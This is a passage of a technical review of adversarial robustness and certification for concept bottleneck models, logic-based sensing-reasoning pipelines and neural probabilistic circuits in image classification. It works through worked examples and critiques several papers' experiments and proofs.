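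The accuracies in the table may not carry over to birds. A ten-class classifier can often rely on an animal's overall shape, whereas a concept predictor depends on details such as throat colour, which noise or denoising may destroy. A denoiser could even replace a faint stripe with plain feathers. The amount of training data may also be a problem. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which doubling the training set raised certified accuracy by only about five percentage points, and the bird dataset has fewer than 12,000 photographs, compared with 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. However, a head with a large margin can give the same label when several concepts are uncertain, so the label may be certifiable even if many concepts are not.

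### When the label bypasses the concepts

Apart from direct smoothing of the label, these certificates require the label to depend on the image only through the certified concept scores. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (Opsahl and Antun, 2024) presents models that give up this property to gain accuracy when training data is scarce. In two of these models, a skip connection carries other image features past the concepts to the output layer.

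Suppose the margin in the running example has an extra term s from a skip connection, and that s starts at 0. At a pixel change of 0.5σ, the concept intervals guarantee that the concepts contribute at least 1.26 to the margin. But if the same pixel change can lower s by more than 1.26, it can change the label while every concept stays within its interval. A valid certificate must therefore also bound s or come from smoothing the whole classifier.

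In these hybrid models, the skip connection can carry nearly all the information needed to predict the label. Opsahl and Antun generated pictures of simple shapes whose concepts, such as colour and stripes, were unrelated to the class. The hybrid models did no worse than a standard network, so they must have used other features to predict the class. A certificate for the concepts of such a model would guarantee almost nothing about its label.

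Opsahl and Antun also introduced an attack that changes the predicted class but not the predicted concepts. It repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make the correct class less likely, but when a concept is close to changing, it reduces or reverses the adjustments that would push that concept over the threshold. They tested this attack on ordinary concept bottleneck models, not on the hybrids. It succeeded on 57.4% of correctly classified test images in the bird dataset, and on 35.5% and 26.6% in two datasets of shapes. A standard attack without the concept-preserving step succeeded by the same criterion on 16.2%, 31.4% and 22.5%.

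An ordinary CBM has no skip connection, so these labels changed because the concept scores did. Opsahl and Antun counted a concept as unchanged if its score stayed on the same side of 0.5. Scores can move enough within that limit to change the label, as in the toy case with three concepts and two species.

The interval certificate already covers this attack because it tracks the exact scores. Giving the head rounded scores would also block it, but when Opsahl and Antun rounded the scores in their bird models, the ordinary CBM became substantially less accurate. The hybrids' accuracy barely changed, as one would expect if most of their information bypasses the concepts.

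## Do logical and probabilistic reasoning layers give stronger guarantees?

Reasoning layers can make a label harder to change when several concepts give overlapping evidence for it. Suppose an attacker makes one network falsely detect a raven, while another correctly detects no black wing. A layer with the rule "every raven has a black wing" then lowers the probability of a raven, and the attacker may have to cause errors in both networks. But the rule also gives the attacker a new way to hide a real raven, by making the second network miss its black wing.

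Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020) studied guarantees for models of this kind in *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines*. Each sensor in a sensing-reasoning pipeline is a neural network that outputs the probability that some statement about the input is true. The statement can be about a concept or a label. A reasoning component combines these probabilities with human knowledge and outputs the probability of the final answer.

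The reasoning component can be a Markov logic network, which is a list of logical rules with weights. It assigns a probability to every possible world, meaning every combination of true and false statements, and each rule that a world breaks makes that world less likely. Breaking a rule with a weight of 3 makes a world about 20 times less likely, because e³ is about 20. Another option is a Bayesian network, a graph of variables connected by arrows. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depend only on the variables whose arrows point to it. For example, "black wing" and "hooked beak" could both point to "raven", with a different probability of a raven for each of the four combinations.

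### A rule can help one answer and hurt the other

Suppose the raven sensor outputs 0.8, the black-wing sensor outputs 0.1, and the raven rule divides the weight of any world that breaks it by 20. Worlds with a raven and a black wing keep their weight of 0.08. Worlds with a raven but no black wing drop from 0.72 to 0.036. Worlds with no raven keep their total weight of 0.2, so the probability of a raven is 0.116 / 0.316, or about 0.37.

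| Case | Raven sensor | Black-wing sensor | Probability of a raven |
|---|---|---|---|
| No raven, no attack | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| No raven, attack on the raven sensor | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| Raven, no attack | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.78 |
| Raven, attack on the black-wing sensor | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.37 |

The rule defeats the attack on the image without a raven. On the image with a raven, the rule makes the answer wrong even though the raven sensor is still right.

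The certificates change in the same way. Without the rule, both answers are safe as long as no sensor moves by 0.3. With the rule, "no raven" is safe up to 0.44 but "raven" only up to 0.21. This rule can only lower the probability of a raven, so it makes "no raven" more robust and "raven" less robust. A rule in the opposite direction, such as "every bird with a black wing and a hooked beak is a raven", would do the reverse.

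### Certifying the sensors and the reasoning separately

Yang and colleagues split the guarantee into two parts:

- Sensing robustness: no image change up to a stated size moves a sensor's probability by more than a limit, which can differ between sensors.
- Reasoning robustness: no set of changes within those limits moves the final probability by more than C.

Together, these guarantee that no image change up to the stated size moves the final probability by more than C. If the probability starts at 0.8 and C is 0.2, it can't fall below 0.6, so the answer stays the same. For the sensing part, Yang and colleagues use the smoothing intervals described in the previous section.

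The reasoning part is #P-hard for general Markov logic networks. #P is a class of counting problems, such as counting the true-or-false assignments that satisfy a logical formula, and no efficient method is known for the hardest of them. Computing a Markov logic network's output can be this hard because it requires adding up the weights of all possible worlds, of which there are 2ⁿ for n statements.

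Yang and colleagues proved that testing robustness is no easier than computing the output. They add an adjustable parameter that raises or lowers the weight of every world in which the answer is true. The output responds most strongly to this parameter when the two answers are equally likely. By repeatedly asking whether the output is robust, one can find that point, and the parameter's value there reveals the original probability. (The proof recovers the probability to within a small relative error. That is easier than exact counting but still intractable in general.)

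These results concern the worst case. If a rule set is simple enough for exact inference and there are few sensors, one can still find the exact reasoning bound. When all but one of the sensor probabilities are fixed, the output of a Markov logic network is a ratio of two linear functions of the remaining one. This ratio either only rises or only falls, so its extremes are at the ends of that sensor's range. The extremes over all the sensors are therefore at corners, where each sensor has its highest or lowest value. The raven example has four corners to check, while a network with 25 sensors has about 34 million.

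Yang and colleagues bound the output without checking every corner. The output is Z₁/Z₂, where Z₂ is the total weight of all worlds and Z₁ is the weight of those in which the answer is true. Dividing the largest possible Z₁ by the smallest possible Z₂ gives a valid but loose upper bound, because the two extremes may require different sensor values. For each sensor, the algorithm therefore adds a term that cancels out when the values agree and can penalise disagreement. It tries many sizes for these terms and keeps the tightest bound.

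Yang and colleagues claim exact bounds for Bayesian networks shaped like binary trees, but their procedure contains an error. A variable's probability is linear in the probability of each variable that points to it. With two such variables, the maximum and minimum are therefore each at one of the four combinations of the endpoints of their probability ranges. The procedure instead treats a point inside those ranges as a possible maximum or minimum.

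Suppose the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. Each concept has a probability of 0.5, which an attacker can move anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. The procedure gives 0.5 as the highest probability of "yes", but moving one concept's probability to 0.1 and the other's to 0.9 gives 0.82. Checking all four combinations of these extreme values would fix the procedure. The error does not affect the paper's experiments, which use Markov logic networks.

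### Primates and stock prices

For their first experiment, Yang and colleagues built PrimateNet from 18 primate classes in ImageNet and seven broader groups, such as "ape" and "lemur". Each of the 25 classes has its own sensor. The rules define which animals belong to each group and which groups cannot overlap. The table gives the percentage of predictions certified as correct when the smoothing noise has a standard deviation of 0.25.

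| L2 change to the image | Share of sensors attacked | With rules | Without rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10% | 85.0 | 53.1 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 60.3 | 52.4 |
| 0.50 | 10% | 76.2 | 20.2 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 34.2 | 20.0 |

The attacker in this experiment can affect only a randomly chosen share of the sensors. But all 25 sensors receive the same photograph, so editing its pixels changes the input to all of them. The figures would apply if each sensor had its own camera and the attacker could reach only some of the cameras, but they do not certify robustness against ordinary adversarial images. The comparison also favours the pipeline, because it receives clean evidence from the other sensors, whereas the results without rules barely change with the share attacked.

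The certified figures in the first row and the reported accuracy also can't describe the same set of predictions. The pipeline certifies 95.0% of predictions as stable but only 85.0% as stable and correct, so 10% are certified but wrong. A certificate covers the unedited image too, so the pipeline should be wrong on at least 10% of unedited images, but Yang and colleagues report 96.1% accuracy without an attack.

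The second experiment extracts share prices from 4,810 news articles about nine companies. The sensors are language models that identify the closing price, the percentage change and whether the price rose or fell. The rules require these to be consistent, so a price of $100 followed by $90 must be paired with a fall of 10%. Here the attacker affects every sensor, but only by lowering its confidence in its top answer by a fixed amount. The experiment therefore tests the reasoning component but does not measure how much an edited article could change the sensors' outputs.

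Lowering confidence by 0.5 left 100% of predictions certified as correct with the rules and 94.7% without them. Lowering it by 0.9 left 58.8% and 38.4%. The baseline results are again inconsistent. Without the rules, certified accuracy at a change of 0.1 was 99.7% but ordinary accuracy was 91.3%, and certified accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy on the same predictions. One measure may count extracted prices and the other individual yes-or-no outputs, but it's unclear from these results how much the rules helped.

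### Certifying the whole pipeline at once

*CARE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) avoids both the hard inference problem and the assumption that some sensors are safe. It trains a graph neural network to approximate the Markov logic network, so computation grows in proportion to the number of connections between statements. It then treats the sensors and the graph network as one classifier and smooths it, so every sensor receives the same noisy image. The certificate is valid even if the approximation is poor, because it applies to the model that runs.

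The main test uses AwA2, a dataset of 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal. One network predicts the animal, 85 predict attributes such as "furry", and 28 predict broader groups such as "big cat". The graph network combines their predictions using 1,590 rules. The table gives certified accuracy in percent on 500 images, with a noise standard deviation of 1.

| Model | L2 radius 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
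|---|---|---|---|
| One network trained with noise | 59.6 | 40.8 | 22.8 |
| An ensemble of networks | 62.2 | 41.8 | 26.8 |
| One network that also predicts the attributes | 51.6 | 45.0 | 34.0 |
| One network trained to be consistent under noise | 54.0 | 44.0 | 36.0 |
| CARE | 87.0 | 78.2 | 61.8 |

These certificates hold in pixel space, and the improvement is large. It is less clear that the logic is responsible, because CARE uses 114 separate networks, and no other model in the table has both separate networks and attribute labels.

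The attribute labels in AwA2 are also the same for every image of an animal. Each attribute network therefore learns to divide the 50 animals into two groups, and together the networks form an error-correcting code like those described earlier. This redundancy could make the label more robust even if the "furry" network pays no attention to fur. (CARE is not a concept bottleneck model either, since one of its networks predicts the animal directly from the image.)

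The gain varies between datasets. For images of 50 five-letter words, certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5 rose from 24.8% to 73.6%. For traffic signs at a radius of 0.4, it rose only from 83.3% to 84.4%, though there was less room for improvement. The word dataset is almost ideal for this method, because only 50 of the nearly 12 million possible five-letter strings are valid.

*COLEP*, by Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024), applies the same approach to conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels designed to contain the right one with a chosen probability. It replaces the Markov logic network with a circuit of additions and multiplications. According to *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, this circuit scores each combination of attributes and labels, and COLEP uses the scores to correct a main network's predictions.

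### Verification through the logic

Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, certify the neural networks and the logic together without smoothing. In one of their examples, one network reports a red light with probability 0.6 and a car in front with probability 0.8. Another chooses to brake with probability 0.7 and to accelerate with probability 0.3. The safety rule requires braking if there is a red light or a car in front. The probability of obeying it is therefore

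0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.8) = 0.724.

A program can translate a set of rules into a formula like this once and then reuse it for every image. The translation is #P-hard, so it may be very slow. Even with the formula in hand, finding the exact range of its result is hard, because the extremes are again at the corners and the number of corners doubles with each input. Manginas and colleagues instead attach the formula to the networks as extra layers and apply interval bound propagation to the whole model.

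They tested this on adding handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.001 per pixel. For sums of two digits, the method certified 90.6% of cases, the same as when a solver found the exact range for the logical part. For five digits, it certified 76.7%, compared with 78.3% for the solver. With changes of up to 0.01 per pixel, the solver verified no five-digit cases in 72 hours. In these tests, approximating the logic therefore lost few certifications and saved a great deal of time.

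But the logic doesn't make the answer more robust in this task, because changing any one digit changes the sum. If each digit is robust with probability 0.952, two digits are both robust 90.6% of the time and five digits 78.2% of the time, which is almost exactly what the solver found.

Manginas and colleagues also tested the driving rule on video frames from a real car, using two six-layer networks. Verification took less than a tenth of a second per frame. The verifier certified 96.8% of frames for changes of 0.00001 per pixel, 82.6% for 0.0001, 6.2% for 0.0005 and none for 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even 0.001 is well below 1/255, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store, so the certificates don't cover any change an attacker could make to the file. Manginas and colleagues expect that training the networks for certification would make it possible to certify substantially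 larger changes.

The driving certificate covers only whether the networks' outputs jointly obey the rule. If an attacker makes one network miss a red light and the other accelerate, the outputs still obey the rule.

### What a probabilistic circuit preserves

A neural probabilistic circuit (NPC) has no main network that predicts the label directly. A recognition model outputs probabilities for the values of each attribute, such as red, blue or white for colour. A probabilistic circuit, which represents a joint distribution using sums and products, then gives the probability of each class for every combination of attributes. The model's output for class y is

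P(y) = sum over combinations a of p(a) × w(y | a),

where p(a) comes from the recognition model and w(y | a) from the circuit.

Chen and Zhao prove that an attack cannot change the class probabilities more than it changes the attribute probabilities, when total variation distance measures both changes. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose an attack changes p to q, and let S be any set of classes. The probability of S falls by

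sum over a of (p(a) − q(a)) × w(S | a).

Each w(S | a) is between 0 and 1, so the sum is largest when w(S | a) is 1 for every combination that loses probability and 0 for every other. The sum then equals the total probability that those combinations lose, which is the total variation distance between p and q. No set of classes can lose more probability than this, which proves the claim. If the attributes are independent given the image, as Chen and Zhao assume, the distance is at most the sum of the distances for the separate attributes.

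The proof works for any fixed table of class probabilities, so it doesn't depend on how a circuit computes them. Chen and Zhao conclude that robustness depends only on the recognition model and that adding a circuit doesn't reduce it. This holds for their upper bound, but the circuit can still affect whether the label changes. For example, a circuit that gives every combination the same class probabilities is perfectly robust.

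The label cannot change if the gap in probability between the two most likely classes is more than twice the total variation distance, because the top class can lose at most that distance and any other class can gain at most the same amount. If two classes have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, a distance of 0.05 is enough for a tie.

Given bounds on the attribute probabilities, this would give a pixel certificate. In the previous section's smoothing example, a pixel change of 0.5σ can move the black-wing, hooked-beak and red-wing scores by at most 0.08, 0.17 and 0.12. These sum to 0.37, so the gap would have to exceed 0.74. With only three yes-or-no concepts, checking the eight corners would give a more precise answer.

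### Giving nearby combinations to the same class

Chen and Zhao also propose a robust version, RNPC, which uses the same trained parts but combines them differently. For example, a no-entry sign has the attributes red, circle and slash. If an attack changes "red" to "blue", an NPC computes the probability of a no-entry sign given a blue circle with a slash, which may be close to zero. RNPC instead counts the blue version as evidence for a no-entry sign, because it differs from the usual combination in only one attribute.

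For each class, RNPC lists the combinations that are common in the training data and most often belong to that class. Let d be the smallest number of attributes in which common combinations of two different classes differ. The neighbourhood of a class contains its common combinations and all uncommon ones that differ from them in at most

r = (d − 1)/2, rounded down,

attributes. This has the same form as the earlier limit on concept flips, and it ensures that the neighbourhoods of different classes don't overlap. RNPC adds up the probability in each neighbourhood and multiplies it by the class probabilities for the common combinations there. If an attack only moves probability around within neighbourhoods, the output doesn't change.

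The experiments use datasets that Chen and Zhao built to have large distances between classes. In MNIST-Add5, each image shows five digits and the label is their sum, but only ten of the 100,000 possible combinations occur. Any two of these ten differ in all five digits, so r is 2. Under an attack on one digit with an L-infinity limit of 0.11, RNPC's average accuracy stayed above 80%, while NPC's fell below 40%. Without an attack, all the models tested, including an ordinary CBM, had at least 99% accuracy.

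RNPC's advantage was largest when the attacker targeted no more than r attributes. When two digits were attacked in MNIST-Add5, its accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the best alternative's. But on a dataset of synthetic faces, it did about as well as NPC, which was already robust.

The advantage also disappeared on traffic signs. Attacking one attribute disturbed the others, probably because the recognition model had learned to infer attributes from each other. For instance, diamond-shaped signs in the dataset are always white, so the model may use the shape to predict the colour. An attack on one attribute could then change more than r attributes. Training on adversarial examples reduced this effect and made both NPC and RNPC more robust.

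The way RNPC weights classes may also have contributed. It sums the class probabilities over a class's common combinations instead of averaging them, which favours classes with many combinations. The traffic-sign dataset has one class made from 12 types of sign and another from a single type, the priority-road sign. Suppose the circuit gives the class a probability of 1 for every common combination. If 90% of the probability is in the priority-road neighbourhood and 10% in that of the larger class, their scores are 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and 0.1 × 12 = 1.2, so RNPC predicts the wrong class. Dividing each score by the number of combinations would remove this bias.

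The same weighting also explains a result on MNIST-Add5. When Chen and Zhao expanded the neighbourhoods to include every possible combination, accuracy was 29.9% both with and without an attack. The model's output no longer depended on the image, and the weighting favoured the sum 26, which three of the ten combinations produce.

All these accuracies come from attacks, so they are upper bounds on the models' true robustness. The attacks target the attributes rather than the final label, and an attacker who optimised directly against RNPC's output might reduce accuracy further, for example by moving a little probability to a class with many combinations.

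### The theorem comparing NPC and RNPC

Chen and Zhao claim to prove that RNPC's worst-case bound is exponentially better than NPC's. Their Theorem 4.7 assumes that the recognition model satisfies ε-differential privacy, which here means that no permitted image change can multiply or divide an attribute probability by more than e^ε. For K independent attributes, the probability of a combination then changes by a factor of at most e^(Kε). With α = e^(Kε) − 1, the theorem gives these bounds on the change in output, measured by total variation distance:

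- NPC: α times half the number of possible combinations.
- RNPC: α.

In MNIST-Add5, NPC's bound is therefore 50,000 times as large as RNPC's, but the difference comes from a loose step in the proof. Chen and Zhao bound the change in each combination's probability by α and add this up over all 100,000 combinations. The privacy assumption gives a much tighter limit, because it implies that a combination with probability p can change by at most α × p. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the changes add up to at most α. The total variation distance is half of that, so NPC's bound becomes α/2, which is smaller than RNPC's.

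The theorem also states that both of its bounds can be exact in the same case. The example in the appendix puts all the probability in one neighbourhood before the attack, and the attack then raises the probability of some combinations outside it by α. The privacy assumption rules this out, because these combinations start with zero probability and multiplying zero by any factor leaves it at zero. The example also requires the attack to make the probabilities of other combinations negative.

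In one experiment, Chen and Zhao add noise to the images to satisfy the privacy assumption approximately, with ε = 0.5. The table shows what the bounds would be for MNIST-Add5 (K = 5) if the assumption held exactly.

| Bound | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| NPC, as published | 50,000 × α | 559,000 |
| RNPC, as published | α | 11.2 |
| NPC, using the limit α × p | α/2 | 5.6 |
| NPC, also using the fact that gains must equal losses | α/(α + 2) | 0.85 |

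Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so only the last bound rules anything out, and it would still allow almost any label to change. This doesn't mean that NPC is more robust than RNPC, since a smaller upper bound doesn't imply a smaller change.

Chen and Zhao also compare the two models' bounds. If every neighbourhood has a probability of at least c on every image, RNPC's bound is at most 1/c times NPC's. But the neighbourhoods don't overlap, so with ten classes c is at most 0.1, and the theorem doesn't rule out an RNPC bound ten times as large as NPC's. The evidence that RNPC is more robust is therefore experimental.

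### A guarantee that redundancy can give

A simpler version of RNPC would have a useful certificate. It would round each attribute to its most likely value and predict the class whose neighbourhood contains the result. If the rounded attributes match one of the class's common combinations, an attacker has to change more than r of them to change the label. If each attribute also has a certified pixel radius, no pixel change up to the (r + 1)th smallest of these radii can change the label. This holds even if one pixel change affects several attributes, because each attribute's radius covers every pixel change up to that size.

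In the smoothing example, the hooked beak can flip at 0.84σ, the red wing at 1.28σ and the black wing at 1.64σ. If the species' common combinations differ in all three concepts, r is 1 and the label is safe up to 1.28σ. If two species differ in only one or two, r is 0 and the certificate ends at 0.84σ, where the first concept can flip. The full traffic-sign dataset has this problem, because some of its signs differ in only one attribute. Chen and Zhao suggest increasing the distance by repeating attributes, but an attack that flips an attribute in the recognition model's output will also flip its copy. A new attribute helps only if an attacker needs a larger pixel change to flip it as well.

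## Does a concept bottleneck make the label or the concepts harder to change?

A model's label can be hard to change while its concepts are easy to change. In the running example, an attack can erase the hooked beak from the predicted concepts without changing the label. A larger margin would make the label more robust, but it would also let an attacker falsify more concepts without changing the label.

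Two papers seem to contradict each other because they report attacks on different targets. Sinha and colleagues (2022) attacked the concepts and found them fragile. Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024) attacked the label and concluded, in *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, that CBMs are inherently more robust than ordinary networks.

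### Attacks on the concepts

Sinha and colleagues attack an image by changing it in many small steps. Each step adjusts every pixel to push the targeted concept scores up or down while keeping the score of the predicted class high. The attack stops if the label changes or the pixel values have changed too much. They tested the attacks on 500 images from each of three datasets: CUB, knee x-rays, and handwritten digits with simple concepts such as "contains a curved line". They left out images that the model had misclassified or whose concepts it had mostly got wrong.

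The table shows how often the attack erased a concept without changing the label. Joint training fits the concept predictor and the head together, while sequential training finishes training the concept predictor before fitting the head. Hybrid training fits only the concept predictor for the first half of training, then fits both together.

| Model and attack | Digits | Birds | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
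| Joint, attack that ignores the concepts | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Joint | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Sequential | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| Hybrid | 51% | 59% | 54% |
| Joint, with adversarial training | 22% | 32% | 5% |
| Hybrid, with adversarial training | 18% | 23% | 1% |

The first row shows that a standard adversarial attack rarely erases concepts, so it is a poor test of whether they are stable. Attacks that added false concepts to bird images introduced about one for every three concepts the model had originally found, and more than 90% of the original concepts remained.

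Sinha and colleagues argue that joint training makes concepts more fragile because the concepts can pick up spurious links to the label. The erasure results fit this explanation, but another x-ray result does not. When the attack targeted all the concepts at once, it moved their scores more in the sequential model (by an average of 1.06) than in the joint one (0.57).

The adversarial training searches for a small change to each training image that makes the predicted concepts as wrong as possible, then trains the model to predict the correct concepts despite that change. This made the bird model less accurate. With hybrid training, label errors rose from 21% to 28% and concept errors from 11% to 18%. The protection has also been measured but not proven, so a better attack might erase more than 23% of the bird concepts.

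The attacks may be more visible than Sinha and colleagues intend. The erasure attack takes up to 1,000 steps of 0.0001, so it can change a pixel value by up to 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the attack's clipping step implies, that is about three times the 8/255 used in many robustness tests.

### Attacks on the label

Rasheed and colleagues compared sequential and joint CBMs with an ordinary network on digits and CUB. All three had the same layers, including a narrow middle layer, but the ordinary network learned only from the labels, so the units in its middle layer did not have to represent named concepts.

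On CUB, the ordinary network was more accurate without an attack and under changes of 0.0005 to 0.001 per pixel. Under larger changes the sequential CBM was more accurate, and at 0.005 it led the ordinary network by 10.7 percentage points and the joint CBM by 9.0. These are small attacks, since 0.005 is slightly more than 1/255. On digits, the sequential CBM led the ordinary network by 3.7 points for changes above 0.1.

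Adversarial training reversed the result on CUB. When Rasheed and colleagues trained all three models on attacked images, the ordinary network was about nine points more accurate under attack than the CBMs. It also did better against two kinds of attack not used in training. On digits, the ordinary network did slightly better after adversarial training, although the ranking varied with the type of attack. Adding concepts to the digit models had no consistent effect, and the joint model's accuracy under attack rose and fell as the number of concepts grew.

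Rasheed and colleagues also argue mathematically that a bottleneck must reduce vulnerability, which they define as the size of the output's gradient with respect to the input. By the chain rule, a CBM's gradient is the product of the gradients of its two stages. They assume that the concept predictor filters out irrelevant variation and conclude that this product is smaller than an ordinary network's gradient. But the chain rule applies equally to the two halves of an ordinary network, and it does not limit the size of either factor. For example, a concept predictor that multiplies its input by 100 has a gradient of 100, even if its output is easy to interpret.

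Their second argument, that concepts carry less information than the image, is true but doesn't guarantee that concepts are harder to change. A single yes-or-no concept carries at most one bit, and an invisible change to the pixels can still flip it.

The two papers' experiments are compatible. Sinha and colleagues could not compare a CBM with an ordinary network because an ordinary network has no named concepts to erase. In most of their tests, the sequential model was more robust than the joint one. Rasheed and colleagues found the same in their label attacks before adversarial training.

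### One generator for both classifiers

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a comparison designed to separate these questions. They gave two classifiers the same generated pictures, which they changed either by adding noise to the image generator's latent code or by flipping concepts inside the generator.

One classifier was an ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used image network. The other was a post-hoc CBM, which adds a concept layer to a trained network, here the same ResNet-50. The concept layer scores each concept by how strongly the network's features point in a direction associated with that concept. The generator stores two numbers for each of its own concepts, one for "present" and one for "absent", and flipping a concept swaps them.

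They used 15 concepts for CUB and 18 for RIVAL-10, a dataset of about 26,000 images in ten easily distinguished classes. They kept only images on which the two classifiers agreed and treated the shared answer as correct, so if both mistook a crow for a raven, "raven" became the correct label.

Random changes to the CUB pictures altered the CBM's label slightly more often:

| Change | Ordinary model's label changed | CBM's label changed |
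|---|---|---|
| Latent noise of 0.05 | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Latent noise of 0.3 | 74.6% | 76.6% |
| One concept flip | 42.7% | 45.0% |
| Five concept flips | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| Ten concept flips | 90.0% | 90.4% |

The CBM did worse in all nine settings, but only the difference at five flips remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Even that evidence is weaker than it looks, because the five image samples used in each test could overlap. On RIVAL-10, both models' labels almost never changed except under ten flips, where about 6% changed.

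In these tests, a changed label is sometimes correct. If the generator turns a black wing red, the new picture may show another species, and a good classifier should then change its label.

### Certifying against concept flips

To get a guarantee, Zhang and colleagues use Bernoulli smoothing, the random flipping of generator concepts mentioned earlier. The classifier labels the pictures generated from many noisy copies of the concepts, and the most common label becomes the prediction.

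Suppose the flip probability is 10% and an attacker flips "red wing". Before the attack, the wing keeps its original state in 90% of the copies. Afterwards it does so in only 10%, while the noise in the other concepts is unchanged. Suppose species A had 96% of the votes before the attack. The worst case is that all of A's missing votes came from the 10% of copies in which the wing was flipped. A then wins 60% of those copies and all of the others, so after the attack its share is

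10% + 0.6 × 90% = 64%.

A still has a majority, so the label is certified against this flip. The same calculation holds for any other concept. If A had started with 94% of the votes, its worst-case share would have been 46%, and the label would not be certified. With two classes, the threshold for certification is 94.4%.

For an attack on d concepts, the method groups the copies by m, the number of attacked concepts that the noise has flipped. If the flip probability is ρ, the attack makes each group

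((1 − ρ) ÷ ρ)^(2m − d)

times as common as before. The worst case gives A's votes to the groups that shrink the most, and the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistical testing, guarantees that no other arrangement is worse. At a flip probability of 10%, certifying two flips takes 99.4% of the votes. The requirement can be slightly lower when several rivals share the remaining votes.

Zhang and colleagues also use Gaussian smoothing, described earlier for pixels, to certify against latent changes. The table gives the average certified radius over only the pictures that the smoothed model classified correctly without abstaining. The radius is an L2 distance for latent changes and a number of flips for concepts.

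| Smoothing noise | CUB, ordinary | CUB, CBM | RIVAL-10, ordinary | RIVAL-10, CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent, 0.01 | 0.0228 | 0.0215 | 0.0246 | 0.0246 |
| Latent, 0.05 | 0.0747 | 0.0672 | 0.1232 | 0.1232 |
| Latent, 0.10 | 0.1034 | 0.0918 | 0.2463 | 0.2463 |
| Latent, 0.30 | 0.1263 | 0.1183 | 0.7376 | 0.7375 |
| Flips, 5% | 0.002 | 0.001 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Flips, 10% | 0.002 | 0.001 | 1.834 | 1.822 |
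| Flips, 20% | 0.009 | 0.002 | 3.000 | 3.084 |

On CUB, the ordinary model has a larger latent radius than the CBM at every noise level. Its smoothed accuracy is also higher, except at the lowest noise level. At 0.10, for example, it is 81.7%, compared with the CBM's 77.2%.

For CUB, the average radius of the flip certificates is 0.009. Each picture's radius is a whole number, so fewer than 1% of the pictures have a certificate against even one flip. The random tests would lead us to expect this. At a flip probability of 5%, a two-class certificate against one flip requires 97.4% of the votes. Although 46% of the copies have no flips, the flip rates measured for the ordinary model imply that its original label gets only about 74% of the votes on average.

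The smoothed models were still 100% accurate at that noise level. Because 46% of the copies are unchanged, the original label usually gets the most votes even if most flips change the classifier's answer.

The certificates for the smoothed models don't measure how many pictures the original classifiers would label the same way after a flip. One random flip changed the ordinary model's label 42.7% of the time, so at most 57.3% of the pictures can keep their label under every possible one-flip change.

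On RIVAL-10, the number of samples limits the radii that can be certified. Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 noisy copies of each picture. Even if every copy gets the same label, the lower confidence bound on that label's share of the votes is about 99.4%. At a flip probability of 5%, that is enough to certify the label against one flip but not two, which would require 99.9%. Both models therefore have the highest radius the test could certify. The latent radii are also close to their limit, which is about 0.25 at a noise level of 0.10, so nearly equal radii on this dataset do not show that the models are equally robust.

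Averaging the radius only over correctly classified pictures can also make a model look better as it fails more often. In a separate CUB test with ten concepts, raising the flip probability from 5% to 30% increased the ordinary model's average radius from 0.0125 to 0.22. But its smoothed accuracy fell from 100% to 12.5%, and the share of all pictures certified against one flip rose only from 1.25% to 1.75%. In the same test, PixPNet, which classifies images by comparing their parts with learned prototypes, had certificates that were about as limited, and random changes altered its label more often than the ordinary model's.

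### What the flip certificates cover

The certificates apply to the smoothed models, whose input is a latent code or a list of generator concepts. Applying a certificate to a photograph would first require finding a code that reproduces it. The reported averages also cover only pictures on which the two classifiers originally agreed.

The flips happen in the generator, not in the CBM's concept layer, so a certificate against one flip does not cover the case where a doctor or birdwatcher overwrites one of the CBM's scores. If the CBM has a linear head, the formulas for linear heads cover that case exactly.

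### Stronger attacks give a different ranking

Zhang and colleagues also ran a gradient-based attack through the generator and the classifier together. The table gives accuracy on generated CUB pictures that both models classified correctly before the attack.

| Where the attack acts | Size | Ordinary | CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent code | 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% |
| Latent code | 0.03 | 8.0% | 23.5% |
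| Generator concepts | 0.01 | 72.0% | 60.5% |
| Generator concepts | 0.03 | 44.0% | 41.0% |

The CBM withstood the latent attacks better and the concept attacks worse. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a bottleneck filters out some latent changes but creates a new way to attack the model. The second claim is doubtful, because the concept attacks changed the generator's concepts, which exist whichever classifier is used. Judging by their sizes, these attacks also appear to make small continuous changes to the concept values, which is a different threat from the full flips the certificates cover.

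The CBM's advantage against latent attacks is consistent with its smaller certified radii, because attacks give only upper bounds on robustness and certificates give only lower bounds. The CBM may appear more robust only because the attacks work less well on it.

The two sets of latent figures probably use different norms as well. At the lowest smoothing noise, the ordinary model's average certified L2 radius of 0.0228 is so close to the maximum possible that most pictures must be certified at 0.01. Yet a latent attack of size 0.01 reduced the smoothed ordinary model's accuracy from 100% to 33.5%. It would explain this if the attack size limited the change to each latent number separately, because small changes to hundreds of numbers add up to a much larger L2 change.

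### Similar classes matter more than the bottleneck

To test the effect of class similarity, Zhang and colleagues added ten classes to RIVAL-10 that were either similar or dissimilar to the original ones. They also repeated the tests with DenseNet-161, another standard image network. The table shows how often random changes altered the label.

| Network and change | Added classes | Ordinary | CBM |
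|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, latent noise of 0.3 | Similar | 8.0% | 6.1% |
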